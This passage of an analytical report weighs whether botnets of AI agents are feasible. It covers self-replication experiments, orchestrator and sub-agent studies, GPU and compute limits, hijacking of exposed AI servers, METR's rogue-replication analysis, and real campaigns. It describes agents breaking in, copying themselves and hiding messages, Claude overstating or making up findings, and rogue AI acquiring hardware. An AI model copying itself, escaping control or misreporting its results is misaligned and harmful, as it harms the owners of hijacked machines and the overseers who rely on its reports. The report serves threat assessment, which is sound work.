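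In the Toronto experiment, unlike the other one, breaking in was harder than copying, because the targets were more varied. Copying succeeded 88% of the time because the worm had tools for installing itself and, in the main runs, didn't have to move its model. An attacker in the real world would have to break into varied targets and also either move the model to each new machine or have one already within reach.

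Air and colleagues also ran a chain of attacks across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first machine. Over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes, the agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different flaw. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. They had given each machine the address of the next target, so the agents did not have to find targets themselves.

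This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. If each hop worked a third of the time, as on the first target, about one chain in 27 would complete all three hops on the first try. In a version of the test where each copy had to launch the next attack without help from the experimenters' software, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B produced a working copy.

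The targets were also unusually easy to attack. They had no firewall for web traffic and no intrusion detection, and each application stored login details for the server it ran on. Real web applications rarely do that, as Air and colleagues acknowledge, so an attacker would normally need further steps to get from the application to the server. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have both GPUs and an exploitable weakness.

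Two outside experts made related criticisms in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system as "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said the agent had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion steps, and that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic concern than a frontier model roaming the internet. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably attract attention.

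The objection about traffic is strong against a worm that copies its whole model to every machine, but weaker against the Toronto design, in which most infected machines receive only the agent's software and use a model that runs elsewhere. Air and colleagues also point out that large model files are routine traffic in organisations that do AI work, which are the ones most likely to own GPUs. The steps in the Palisade experiment were familiar, and the researchers didn't claim to have found a new kind of attack. The experiment was new because a model performed the whole sequence without a person.

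### Why 13,000 copies is an upper bound

Palisade also built a public simulator, which projects how far copies would spread if agents succeeded as often and as quickly in the real world as in the experiment. In one scenario, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weakly defended as those in the laboratory, and it leaves out the search for victims because the agents in the experiment already knew which machines to attack.

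A simple calculation comes close to the simulator's figure and makes another problem visible. Suppose that every copy attacks one new machine per round and succeeds with probability s. After r rounds, one agent has become

N = (1 + s)ʳ

Each replication in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes. If a round takes 45 minutes, twelve hours allows 16 rounds, and the formula gives about 13,300 copies at Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%. Lower success rates give far fewer copies, about 96 at 33% and about 16 at 19%.

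Reaching 13,000 copies would require every copy to be as capable as Opus. But in the experiment Opus installed Qwen models, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. If one Opus agent kept attacking throughout and every Qwen model it planted joined in with a 19% success rate, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. That is still a lot of hijacked servers, and an attacker could run many Opus agents at once. But when a strong model plants weaker ones, the growth rate depends largely on how capable the weaker ones are.

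This calculation keeps the simulator's other generous assumptions. The Toronto worm, on a network of only 33 machines, grew at a roughly steady pace at first and then slowed as the easy targets ran out. An outbreak on the internet would start with far more targets, but it would also use up the easiest ones first.

### How small can the model be?

Smaller models can run on more machines, so how small a model can be and still be useful matters a good deal to the botnet argument. Palisade's smallest successful model had 27 billion parameters. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models with as few as 4 billion. Each model received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw in it, and had to produce an input that would crash the flawed version but not the repaired one. This is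 ordinary work for people who fix software. Crashing a program is far from controlling a machine, but both require a combination of diagnosis and execution.

Each of the 12 model configurations tried ten tasks three times each. The smallest model succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs and the best models in 21. All the configurations solved most of the six easier tasks, while the harder ones needed a model with 27 billion parameters. Versions that stored their weights less precisely solved about as much as the full versions while using as little as a quarter of the memory.

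The failures followed the pattern that Guan and colleagues had seen in their worm. In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, successful or not, the model named the vulnerable function and was broadly right about the flaw, but it often couldn't produce an input that exploited it. Two teams using different models and tasks have now found that small models are better at diagnosis than at execution. This suggests that a stronger model might be able to make up for their weaknesses, although some of its help would have to be working code, not just advice.

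*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports newer tests from Anthropic on replication across cheap connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, could complete the whole process in simplified tests, as could stronger models. Palisade's result for Qwen3.6-27B is consistent with these findings, because Palisade's targets had data-centre GPUs, on which running a model is a much more standard job, and even there the model failed two times out of three.

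Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The other experiments give this forecast mixed support. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. But in the tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.6 and the later Qwen3.8 each succeeded in 21 of 30 runs. Ten tasks are too few to show that progress has stalled, but the equal scores are a reason not to rely on the forecast's date.

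### Which of the four elements did the experiments show?

The experiments show that small open models can do real offensive work against weak, undefended targets, which supports the first premise of the botnet argument for such targets. They partly support the third premise, because models ran on machines that agents had captured, but the researchers had made sure that suitable machines were available.

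The second premise requires a stronger model that directs weaker ones. The Toronto worm had no stronger model, because its agents all used the same one and shared what they found. The closest laboratory test is Palisade's runs with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in which a strong model broke into a machine and left a weaker one running on it. But the runs ended once the weaker model had answered a query, and the strong model never gave it a task or corrected its mistakes.

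| Element | Toronto worm | Palisade, open models | Palisade, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents that can reason | Yes, but with no stronger agent above them | Yes, but with no stronger agent above them | Installed but never put to work |
| Strong orchestrator | No | No | Only as an installer |
| Captured hardware that runs the model | Only in the separate test | Yes | Yes |
| Survival against active defenders | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

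## What does a stronger orchestrator add to weaker sub-agents?

The second premise of the botnet argument is that a stronger model can plan for weaker ones and correct their mistakes. The orchestrator splits a goal into tasks small enough for its sub-agents and tracks the whole operation, while each sub-agent works only on its own part. The orchestrator also checks the results. When a task fails, it decides whether to retry it with the same sub-agent and better instructions, give it to another sub-agent or drop it.

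The Toronto worm's failures give a rough idea of how much a stronger orchestrator could help. An orchestrator could keep records for its sub-agents and stop them from repeating failed attacks, but the worm's harness already did both with ordinary software. A better-informed model could also supply knowledge the sub-agents lack. A hint might have been enough in the quarter of failed break-ins where the worm couldn't find the vulnerable component.

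Faulty code caused two-thirds of the failures, and advice doesn't make a model much better at writing code. The orchestrator could write the code itself, but then the sub-agent would do little more than run it and would have little advantage over ordinary malware. Bad plans, which an orchestrator seems best placed to fix, caused less than a tenth of the failures. The worm could attack any machine from any other, so bad plans might matter more in an operation where the agents have to work through a network in a particular order.

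### Search teams at Anthropic

The best evidence that a strong model can use weaker ones effectively comes from search tasks. In June 2025, Anthropic described the system behind Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts several sub-agents that search at the same time and report only the important findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them, but the single agent, which ran its searches one after another, did not.

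Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to using more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. An agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*. The team therefore used far more tokens than the single agent, and we can't tell from the 90.2% figure how much of the improvement came from delegation.

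Anthropic ran a more informative test with Claude Opus 4.5, varying the model in each role. The tasks were again difficult searches. The orchestrator had no web access and had to rely on its sub-agents.

| Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, working alone | None | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 (the weakest of the three) | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
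| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Replacing Sonnet with Opus as the orchestrator added 19 percentage points, while replacing Haiku with Opus as the sub-agents added only five. This is probably the clearest support for the second premise. But Haiku 4.5 is not very weak. It scored 53% by itself on a public benchmark of web research, compared with 68% for Opus 4.5, and a model small enough to run on most hijacked machines could be much further behind. Failure also matters less in searching, because a search that finds nothing wastes only a little time, while a failed attack can crash the target or alert its owner.

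Sub-agents may add less as the lead model improves. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic reported 86.57% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent system and 83.73% for the same model alone. The tests differ, so this isn't a clean comparison with Opus 4.5. Weak sub-agents would still be useful in a botnet even if the orchestrator could do each task better itself, mainly because they run on machines inside a victim's network or on computing power that costs the attacker nothing.

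### When coordination hurts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving each team roughly the same token budget as a single agent. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another, and in an independent team, they never communicated. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and also let its sub-agents talk among themselves. The comparison covered 260 combinations, using nine models and six benchmarks.

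On average, the teams did about as well as single agents (0.3% worse), but the difference varied greatly between tasks, as the results for centralised teams show.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
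| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time, such as a company's filings and the news about its regulators. In Minecraft, where players craft objects from materials, each step depends on the one before. The orchestrator created unnecessary subtasks in that game, and the team used its budget discussing them.

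A cyber operation includes work that splits well among sub-agents, such as attacking fifty unrelated machines, and work that doesn't, such as getting deeper into one network, where each step depends on what the last one uncovered. Of the six benchmarks, the command-line one is closest to hacking because it includes system administration and security tasks. The orchestrator made the results on it worse, but Kim and colleagues used only 20 of its tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

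Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. Weak models fall below that threshold more often, so a team has more room to help them. However, their tests of mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark are less encouraging for a botnet. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only strong models. In all three companies' model families, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one.

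This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the orchestrator matters more. Token budgets may explain part of the conflict, because Kim and colleagues allowed an average of only 4,800 tokens per trial, which leaves a strong orchestrator little room to check and reassign work. Their weak models, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, may also have been too weak to carry out a good plan. If so, a strong orchestrator can make up for a moderate gap in ability but not a large one, and the botnet argument depends on where that limit lies. Neither team tested a frontier model directing models small enough to run on a single hijacked graphics processor.

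### How errors multiply

Kim and colleagues also reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not how many more mistakes the agents make. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

Checking does help, though, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the reason. Suppose that a job has n parts, that each part independently goes wrong with probability p, and that one undetected error ruins the whole. Without any checking, the chance of failure is

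F = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, the chance falls to

F = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If a job has ten parts and each goes wrong 5% of the time, the job fails in 40% of cases without a checker. An orchestrator that catches four out of five errors reduces the failure rate to just under 10%.

The model fits a many-step intrusion into one network, where a single mistake can end the attempt. It is a much worse fit for a botnet that attacks many separate machines, because a sub-agent's failure on one machine doesn't harm the work on the others. An attacker who only wants as many machines as possible therefore gains less from a checker than one who wants a particular database.

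An orchestrator helped most with keeping track of facts. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the baseline rate of failing to use something already established was 16% to 25%. The rate fell to 8% in centralised teams and 11% in decentralised ones, but stayed at 24% among agents that never communicated. Losing context is one of the main weaknesses of small models, so this result is relevant to the botnet even though it comes from ordinary office and research tasks.

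### A planner with reliable tools

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tests the division between planning and execution on simulated company networks. It describes a system for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation's network to find its weaknesses. A language model chooses the next step in general terms, and a specialised program works out the details and carries it out. The researchers built 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines, all with known types of weakness and none with defenders.

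With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, meaning that at least one of five runs captured at least one valuable file or machine. When the same model had to write every command itself, it succeeded in only three, which was the best result among the alternatives that Singer and colleagues tried. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15. In nine networks, it captured everything valuable across the five runs.

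Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, testing ten models on ten of the networks. When the models had to choose detailed actions instead of general steps, none succeeded in any network. When they could choose general steps but not consult the system's records of the network, each model succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

The planner's strength mattered less. All ten models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in at least six of the ten networks. But Haiku wasted 35 minutes of one run infecting the same 15 web servers twice, which a better planner would probably have avoided.

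Incalmo's executors were ordinary programs. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of them with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed in all three networks they tried, and results with Sonnet 4 were similar. It could still succeed when they replaced only one type of program. Incalmo is close to the reverse of a botnet in which a strong orchestrator directs weaker agents, because it worked with a modest planner as long as the execution was reliable.

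The models in these tests are old, and the agents could take only ten steps on each task. A year later, the small open model in the Toronto worm broke into machines with much less help from ready-made programs. The failure in three networks is therefore a poor guide to what sub-agents can do now. But Incalmo still raises a problem for the botnet argument, because an attacker has little reason to put models on the hijacked machines if conventional programs can carry out a model's plans against known weaknesses. The exception is when the targets are too varied for those programs to handle.

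### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that divided its work in a similar way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

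The group had built software that used Claude both to split the attacks into tasks and to carry out those tasks. The software also kept records, moved the operation from one phase to the next and combined the results. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear how much of the coordination Claude did and how much the software did. This matters for the second premise because a program that passes tasks along in a fixed order isn't a planner.

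Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, since it could observe only the group's use of Claude. The percentage is a share of the labour, and people kept most of the decisions that could have ruined the operation. They chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen login details and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

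The human operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In the error model above, people accounted for much of d, the share of errors caught. An orchestrator working without people would have to catch the false reports itself, and if it is the same model as its sub-agents, it may well accept them as true.

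Every request in the campaign went through Anthropic's service, and over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them. The campaign had no weak sub-agents and no stolen hardware to run them on.

Most of the systems in these studies used capable models throughout or left the execution to ordinary programs. The studies are therefore much better evidence that a model can direct an operation than that weak models can do the work it assigns.

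### The price of central control

An orchestrator slows an operation down. Centralised teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments needed about 28 rounds of reasoning per task, compared with seven for a single agent. For a team of n agents, they fitted the number of rounds to

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts about 157 rounds for ten agents. The formula comes from small teams whose members all worked on the same task, so it would be a mistake to apply it to thousands of agents with separate targets. A large botnet would have a simpler problem. If an orchestrator needs 30 seconds to read a report and respond, it can deal with 120 reports an hour. A thousand sub-agents that each report once an hour would need more than eight orchestrators at work, and those would have to keep one another informed.

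The orchestrator also has to exchange tasks and results with the infected machines, and defenders can look for that traffic. If the orchestrator is a frontier model, its provider also handles every request. The 2025 campaign went unnoticed for a while, but Anthropic eventually detected its sustained activity.

An orchestrator's mistakes affect every sub-agent that depends on it. If it accepts a false report, it can send many of them to try a password that doesn't work. A gap in its understanding does more lasting damage, because another attempt is likely to fail for the same reason. Singer and colleagues traced Incalmo's failures in three networks to such a gap. Its planner did not seem to understand that a network can look different from different places inside it.

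The operation also depends on the planner. If defenders or a provider remove it, the sub-agents can finish their current tasks but won't get new ones unless the attacker has a replacement ready.

A leaderless swarm doesn't depend on a planner that could be lost, but without a common plan its agents may duplicate or obstruct one another's work. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that communication matters more than leadership, at least in small teams. Averaged over six benchmarks, decentralised teams solved 47.7% of tasks, centralised teams 46.3%, and agents that never communicated 37.0%. The Toronto worm fits this pattern, since its copies shared what they found and took over 70% of the network with no agent in charge.

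In Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams, every agent could talk to every other, which would quickly become unmanageable in a large botnet. Agents can instead leave messages where others will find them. The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach did this with hidden files and directory names, according to *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. Investigators can also find such messages and use them as evidence.

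An attacker could try to get the benefits of both arrangements by letting an orchestrator's sub-agents talk to one another. Kim and colleagues tested hybrid teams of this kind. The teams needed about 44 rounds per task, more than any other arrangement, and solved 45.2% of the tasks, slightly fewer than a single agent.

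## Where would the computing power come from?

An ordinary bot does almost no computing. The webcams in the Mirai botnet only had to receive a target's address and send traffic to it, which even a very cheap chip can do. A sub-agent that reasons for itself has to run a language model or reach one over the network, and few hijacked machines can run a useful one. This probably limits the size of a botnet of AI agents more than anything else.

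### How much memory a model takes

The main requirement is memory, preferably on a GPU. If a model has P billion parameters and stores each of them in b bits, its weights take up about

M = P × b / 8

gigabytes. The table applies this to three sizes of model that appeared in the experiments on small open models.

| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
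| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. A typical camera or router has less than one gigabyte of memory, so it can't hold even the smallest of these models. Many laptops could hold the 4-billion-parameter model, but the harder tasks in the tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues needed a 27-billion-parameter model. At four bits per parameter, that model would just about fit on a good gaming card. Most gaming cards have 8 to 16 gigabytes, and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, one of the largest, has 32. A model can also run on an ordinary processor, but much more slowly, which is a serious drawback for an agent that queries its model hundreds of times per target.

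The Toronto worm's model needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Guan and colleagues argue that such GPUs are common. Using Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $472 billion over four financial years and reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, they estimate that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. This estimate is probably too high, because the revenue includes networking equipment. Even if all of it came from GPUs, at $40,000 each it would correspond to fewer than 12 million. More importantly, many of these GPUs belong to large cloud companies and AI developers, which protect their computers far better than a dental clinic does. Guan and colleagues leave open how common GPU machines are on the networks that a worm would actually reach.

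### Sharing the GPUs

To get around the shortage, copies of the Toronto worm on machines without a GPU send their queries to captured machines that have one. If one of those machines is overloaded or becomes unavailable, the worm redirects the queries to another.

Running such a botnet takes few GPUs. In the main runs, 15 networks running at the same time shared the researchers' 30 GPUs, the equivalent of two each. Two GPUs could answer about ten queries at once, which was enough for the 20 or so copies in an average run.

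On a network with fewer GPUs, the agents would have to wait. Suppose that a share g of the infected machines have a GPU and that each GPU can answer c queries at once. The number of agents competing for each place is then

W = 1 / (g × c)

In Toronto, the older GPUs could answer about three queries at once and the newer ones about six. Five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU servers, so with one agent per machine and six queries per GPU, there would be about one agent for each query the GPUs could answer at once. If only one machine in 500 had a GPU, there would be about 83 agents for each. Agents spend some of their time running commands instead of querying the model, so the queue would be shorter than this suggests, but the operation would still be very slow.

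Sharing a GPU server adds little traffic. In March 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that secures AI agents, captured a 140,000-character prompt (about 140 kilobytes) from an attacker's agent. Three hundred queries of that length would total 42 megabytes. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which Palisade's agents copied to every new machine, were nearly 3,000 times as large. But the pattern of the traffic could still reveal the worm, since cameras don't normally exchange long passages of text with a GPU server hundreds of times.

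Setting up a new GPU machine was also less reliable than ordinary copying. In the separate test with real GPUs, the worm started a working copy of itself in 93.8% of attempts, but got the model running on the new machine too in only 68.8%. The researchers had given the agent administrator login details for those machines, so both figures leave out the difficulty of breaking in. If the worm had broken in on 44% of attempts, as it did in the main runs, about 30% of attempts would have ended with another machine running the model.

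### Is stolen hardware free?

Guan and colleagues write that an attacker's marginal cost, the cost of infecting one more machine, is zero because someone else pays for the computing. This is right as far as spending goes. Most of the worm's attempts failed, and an attacker who rents GPUs pays for every failed attempt, so free computing makes it affordable to use an agent that often fails.

Stolen computing power has a market price. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for login details to AI services, and thefts that left victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A criminal who uses captured GPUs to spread a worm gives up what they could earn by selling access to them, so the worm is worthwhile only if it brings in more. This would matter less to a government trying to disrupt an enemy's networks, or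 to an AI trying to keep copies of itself running.

Many other criminals want the same machines. Microsoft (2026) found intruders on AI servers stealing login details, getting into databases and making money from the computing power, in one case by mining cryptocurrency. According to Techzine, researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026. They traced these to a commercial operation that found exposed servers, checked that they worked and sold access. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that another company, GreyNoise, recorded over 91,000 sessions between October and January. GreyNoise believes that security researchers, not criminals, were behind one of the two campaigns it identified.

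Owners may also notice that their machines have been hijacked. Using only network traffic, the security company Darktrace spotted a compromised AI gateway (a server that passes requests on to AI models) when the gateway contacted a cryptocurrency-mining service a few minutes after downloading mining software. A worm that only runs a model wouldn't contact a mining service, but it would keep an expensive GPU busy, and an owner who uses the GPU is likely to wonder why it has slowed down.

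An attacker therefore has to keep replacing machines. If it captures a GPU machines a day and keeps each for an average of T days, the number it holds settles at

N = a × T

If each machine lasts ten days, the attacker would need ten new ones a day to hold 100 machines, and a thousand a day to hold 10,000. It might pay nothing for them, but it would have to keep finding machines that were both suitable and vulnerable.

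### Using a model that is already running

An attacker can avoid installing a model by using one that someone else already runs. Many organisations run open models on their own servers, and some leave these servers accessible to anyone on the internet. *LLMjacking evolved* (Michael Clark, 2026) cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries that use Ollama, a popular program for running open models. Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, coined the word "LLMjacking" in 2024 for the theft of access to cloud AI services, and people now also use it for the abuse of exposed servers.

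Most of what researchers know about this abuse comes from honeypots, decoys that look like unprotected AI servers and record what visitors send. An agent normally sends its full instructions with every query, so an attacker who uses a stranger's server reveals those instructions to anyone monitoring it. Clark points out that owners who expose a server by mistake are usually not monitoring it.

Between March and May 2026, Zenity's honeypots caught three operators trying to use them to run agents for offensive work. The first used Strix, a publicly available security-testing program, with instructions to keep going without asking permission. The operator aimed it at a French auction house's website and kept telling it to retry, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. The second sent definitions of 150 hacking tools but didn't name a target. The third used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, with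 instructions that discouraged it from refusing to reverse-engineer websites, but sent only test messages such as "hello".

In June, Sysdig observed a more developed system, an automated hacking tool that someone had connected to an exposed Ollama server. It ran for about eight and a half hours on 12 June and six and a half hours on 14 June. The tool used the model to decide what to do at every stage of an attack, from identifying the target's software to searching captured files for passwords. All the targets were on private practice networks, and the operator kept adding stages and rewriting old ones, so Clark concludes that the tool was still in development. He says its purpose is unclear and could be legitimate, although taking the computing power was not.

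The tool requested at least seven models by name, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server can't provide. Clark infers that the operator had simply swapped a paid service for a free one. The open models it requested had between 4 and 70 billion parameters.

Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar published the third case on 21 October. Over the summer, a Symantec honeypot captured the complete instructions of an agent that looks for exposed AI models and uses them to plan attacks. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into machines, stealing login details, installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting machines it had lost. It had about 74 tools, some for managing botnets. *Hackers hijack exposed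 AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a request from another address a day later contained a mining script apparently meant for camera servers.

Symantec's researchers say that in this scheme the stolen model "plans and drives the attack". The Toronto worm ran its sub-agents' reasoning on captured GPUs, but this agent would use a hijacked model as the planner and put ordinary mining software on its victims' machines. The result would be an AI-operated botnet whose operator runs on someone else's computer and whose bots cannot reason. Using a hijacked model also removes a weakness of operations like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers' own accounts could be banned. But if the exposed server is a gateway to a commercial model, the provider still sees every request and can cut off the account being billed.

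These cases show that attackers want free computing for offensive agents, but they don't show that attackers can run a large operation on it. Symantec's honeypot never executed the agent's tools. It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most of the requests were checks for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. The count of 175,000 servers is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how powerful the machines are or which models they run. An attacker is limited to whatever model the owner installed, and loses access when the owner adds a password.

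### METR's 10,000 GPUs

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication was the first detailed treatment of how AI agents outside human control might obtain hardware on a large scale. It mainly considered agents that buy hardware with money they earn, for example through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to trick a company into paying them. METR calculated that capturing 5% of that criminal market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could then buy data-centre GPUs through shell companies, or gaming cards from ordinary shops, and run them in hidden clusters that the authorities would struggle to find.

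METR imagined a scale of 10,000 H100 equivalents, or the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. At the prices Guan and colleagues give, that many H100s would cost $250 million to $400 million, which a year or two of the fraud METR imagined could pay for. They would be less than 0.1% of the data-centre GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia has shipped.

METR saw no decisive barrier to growth on this scale, but the people who worked on the analysis disagreed about how much the threat mattered. METR then gave lower priority to rogue replication as a threshold, meaning a level of ability at which AI developers would have to take stronger precautions. That choice was defensible, because an AI that could build a fraud business worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be a serious danger even before it bought any GPUs.

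Since then, the Toronto and Palisade experiments have made theft look like a more realistic way to get hardware, and it avoids the identity checks METR's agents would have faced. Agents can also now use exposed AI servers for reasoning without breaking into them. An operation can therefore start with much less ability than METR's agents needed, but nobody has shown one growing to anything near the scale METR considered.

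| What the figure counts | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs serving each network in the main Toronto runs | 2 | Guan and colleagues |
| GPU machines in the separate Toronto test | 5 | Guan and colleagues |
| METR's rogue population | 10,000 H100 equivalents | METR |
| Exposed Ollama servers | About 175,000 | Clark |
| Devices in the Mirai botnet | About 300,000 | CRN |
| Data-centre GPUs shipped in four years | 15 to 20 million | Guan and colleagues |

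There are about as many exposed servers as there were Mirai devices, but that doesn't show how many capable AI agents the servers could run. A server that runs a 4-billion-parameter model on an old processor has a tiny fraction of an H100's computing power, and nobody has published the figures needed to convert the number of exposed servers into an equivalent number of H100s.

### Competing with better models

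Competition for hardware is another reason to doubt that rogue AI would grow in this way. An AI that has escaped human control, or a criminal's open model, will usually be weaker than the best models of its time but need the same hardware. Suppose the best model earns its operator $5 per GPU-hour and the rogue's model earns $2. Companies with the better model can pay up to $5 an hour in rent without losing money. If they compete for a limited supply of GPUs, the rent will rise above $2, and the rogue will lose money on every hour it rents. This disadvantage grows as the rogue falls further behind the best models.

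The usual reply is that a worm doesn't pay for the servers it hijacks, so it can keep running even if its work is worth almost nothing per hour. Crimes such as fraud also bring in money that legitimate companies can't compete for, however good their models are.

This reply is more convincing for small operations than for large ones. Other criminals also commit fraud and steal hardware, and some will have better models, perhaps through stolen accounts with the leading providers. As GPUs become more valuable, their owners have more reason to protect them, so a rogue AI that avoids paying high rents may face better security. To reach METR's 10,000 H100 equivalents, it would have to repeatedly beat both the owners and other thieves.

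A smaller botnet could avoid most of that competition. If each captured GPU could handle three to six queries at once, as the Toronto team's hardware could, a hundred of them could serve 300 to 600 agents at a time, and more agents could take turns. Capturing a hundred suitable machines and replacing the ones that owners reclaim would be hard, but the agents wouldn't have to outbid anyone or take a noticeable share of the world's GPUs.

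## What have attackers done so far?

No attack reported by early December 2026 appears to combine all four elements of the botnet argument. Attackers have run teams of AI agents, used an AI to operate an ordinary botnet and installed agents on other people's machines, but in separate operations. The cases differ most in where the AI runs, which affects who pays for the computing and who can switch it off.

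### Agents on the attacker's own computers

In November 2026, the security company Acronis described an operation that at first seems to match most of the full scenario. One person had built BOSSAI, a system of 12 AI agents, and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems, according to Acronis' *BOSSAI*.

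The evidence is unusually detailed because it comes from the attacker's own server, which at first looked like a misconfigured development system. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the attacker's command history and victims' data, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). Acronis has little doubt that one man in Hualien City, Taiwan, ran the whole operation.

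Perhaps 25 of his hundreds of targets had faced a serious attack by the time the researchers looked. The agents collected data or got into systems at about 10 organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. They attacked about 15 others without a confirmed break-in (Reyes, 2026, *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*). In at least eight other countries, they had only scanned targets or put them in a queue.

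The worst confirmed theft was of fire and ambulance dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, including the times and street-level locations of incidents. Acronis's summary also lists medical data among the confirmed thefts, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of a Taipei patient-data platform shows only that anyone could have read the records. In Thailand, the attacker selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions, and his agents took data from three universities.

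The agents that Acronis describes as "working together" did not communicate with one another. The attacker did the orchestrator's job by hand, copying one agent's output and pasting it into another.

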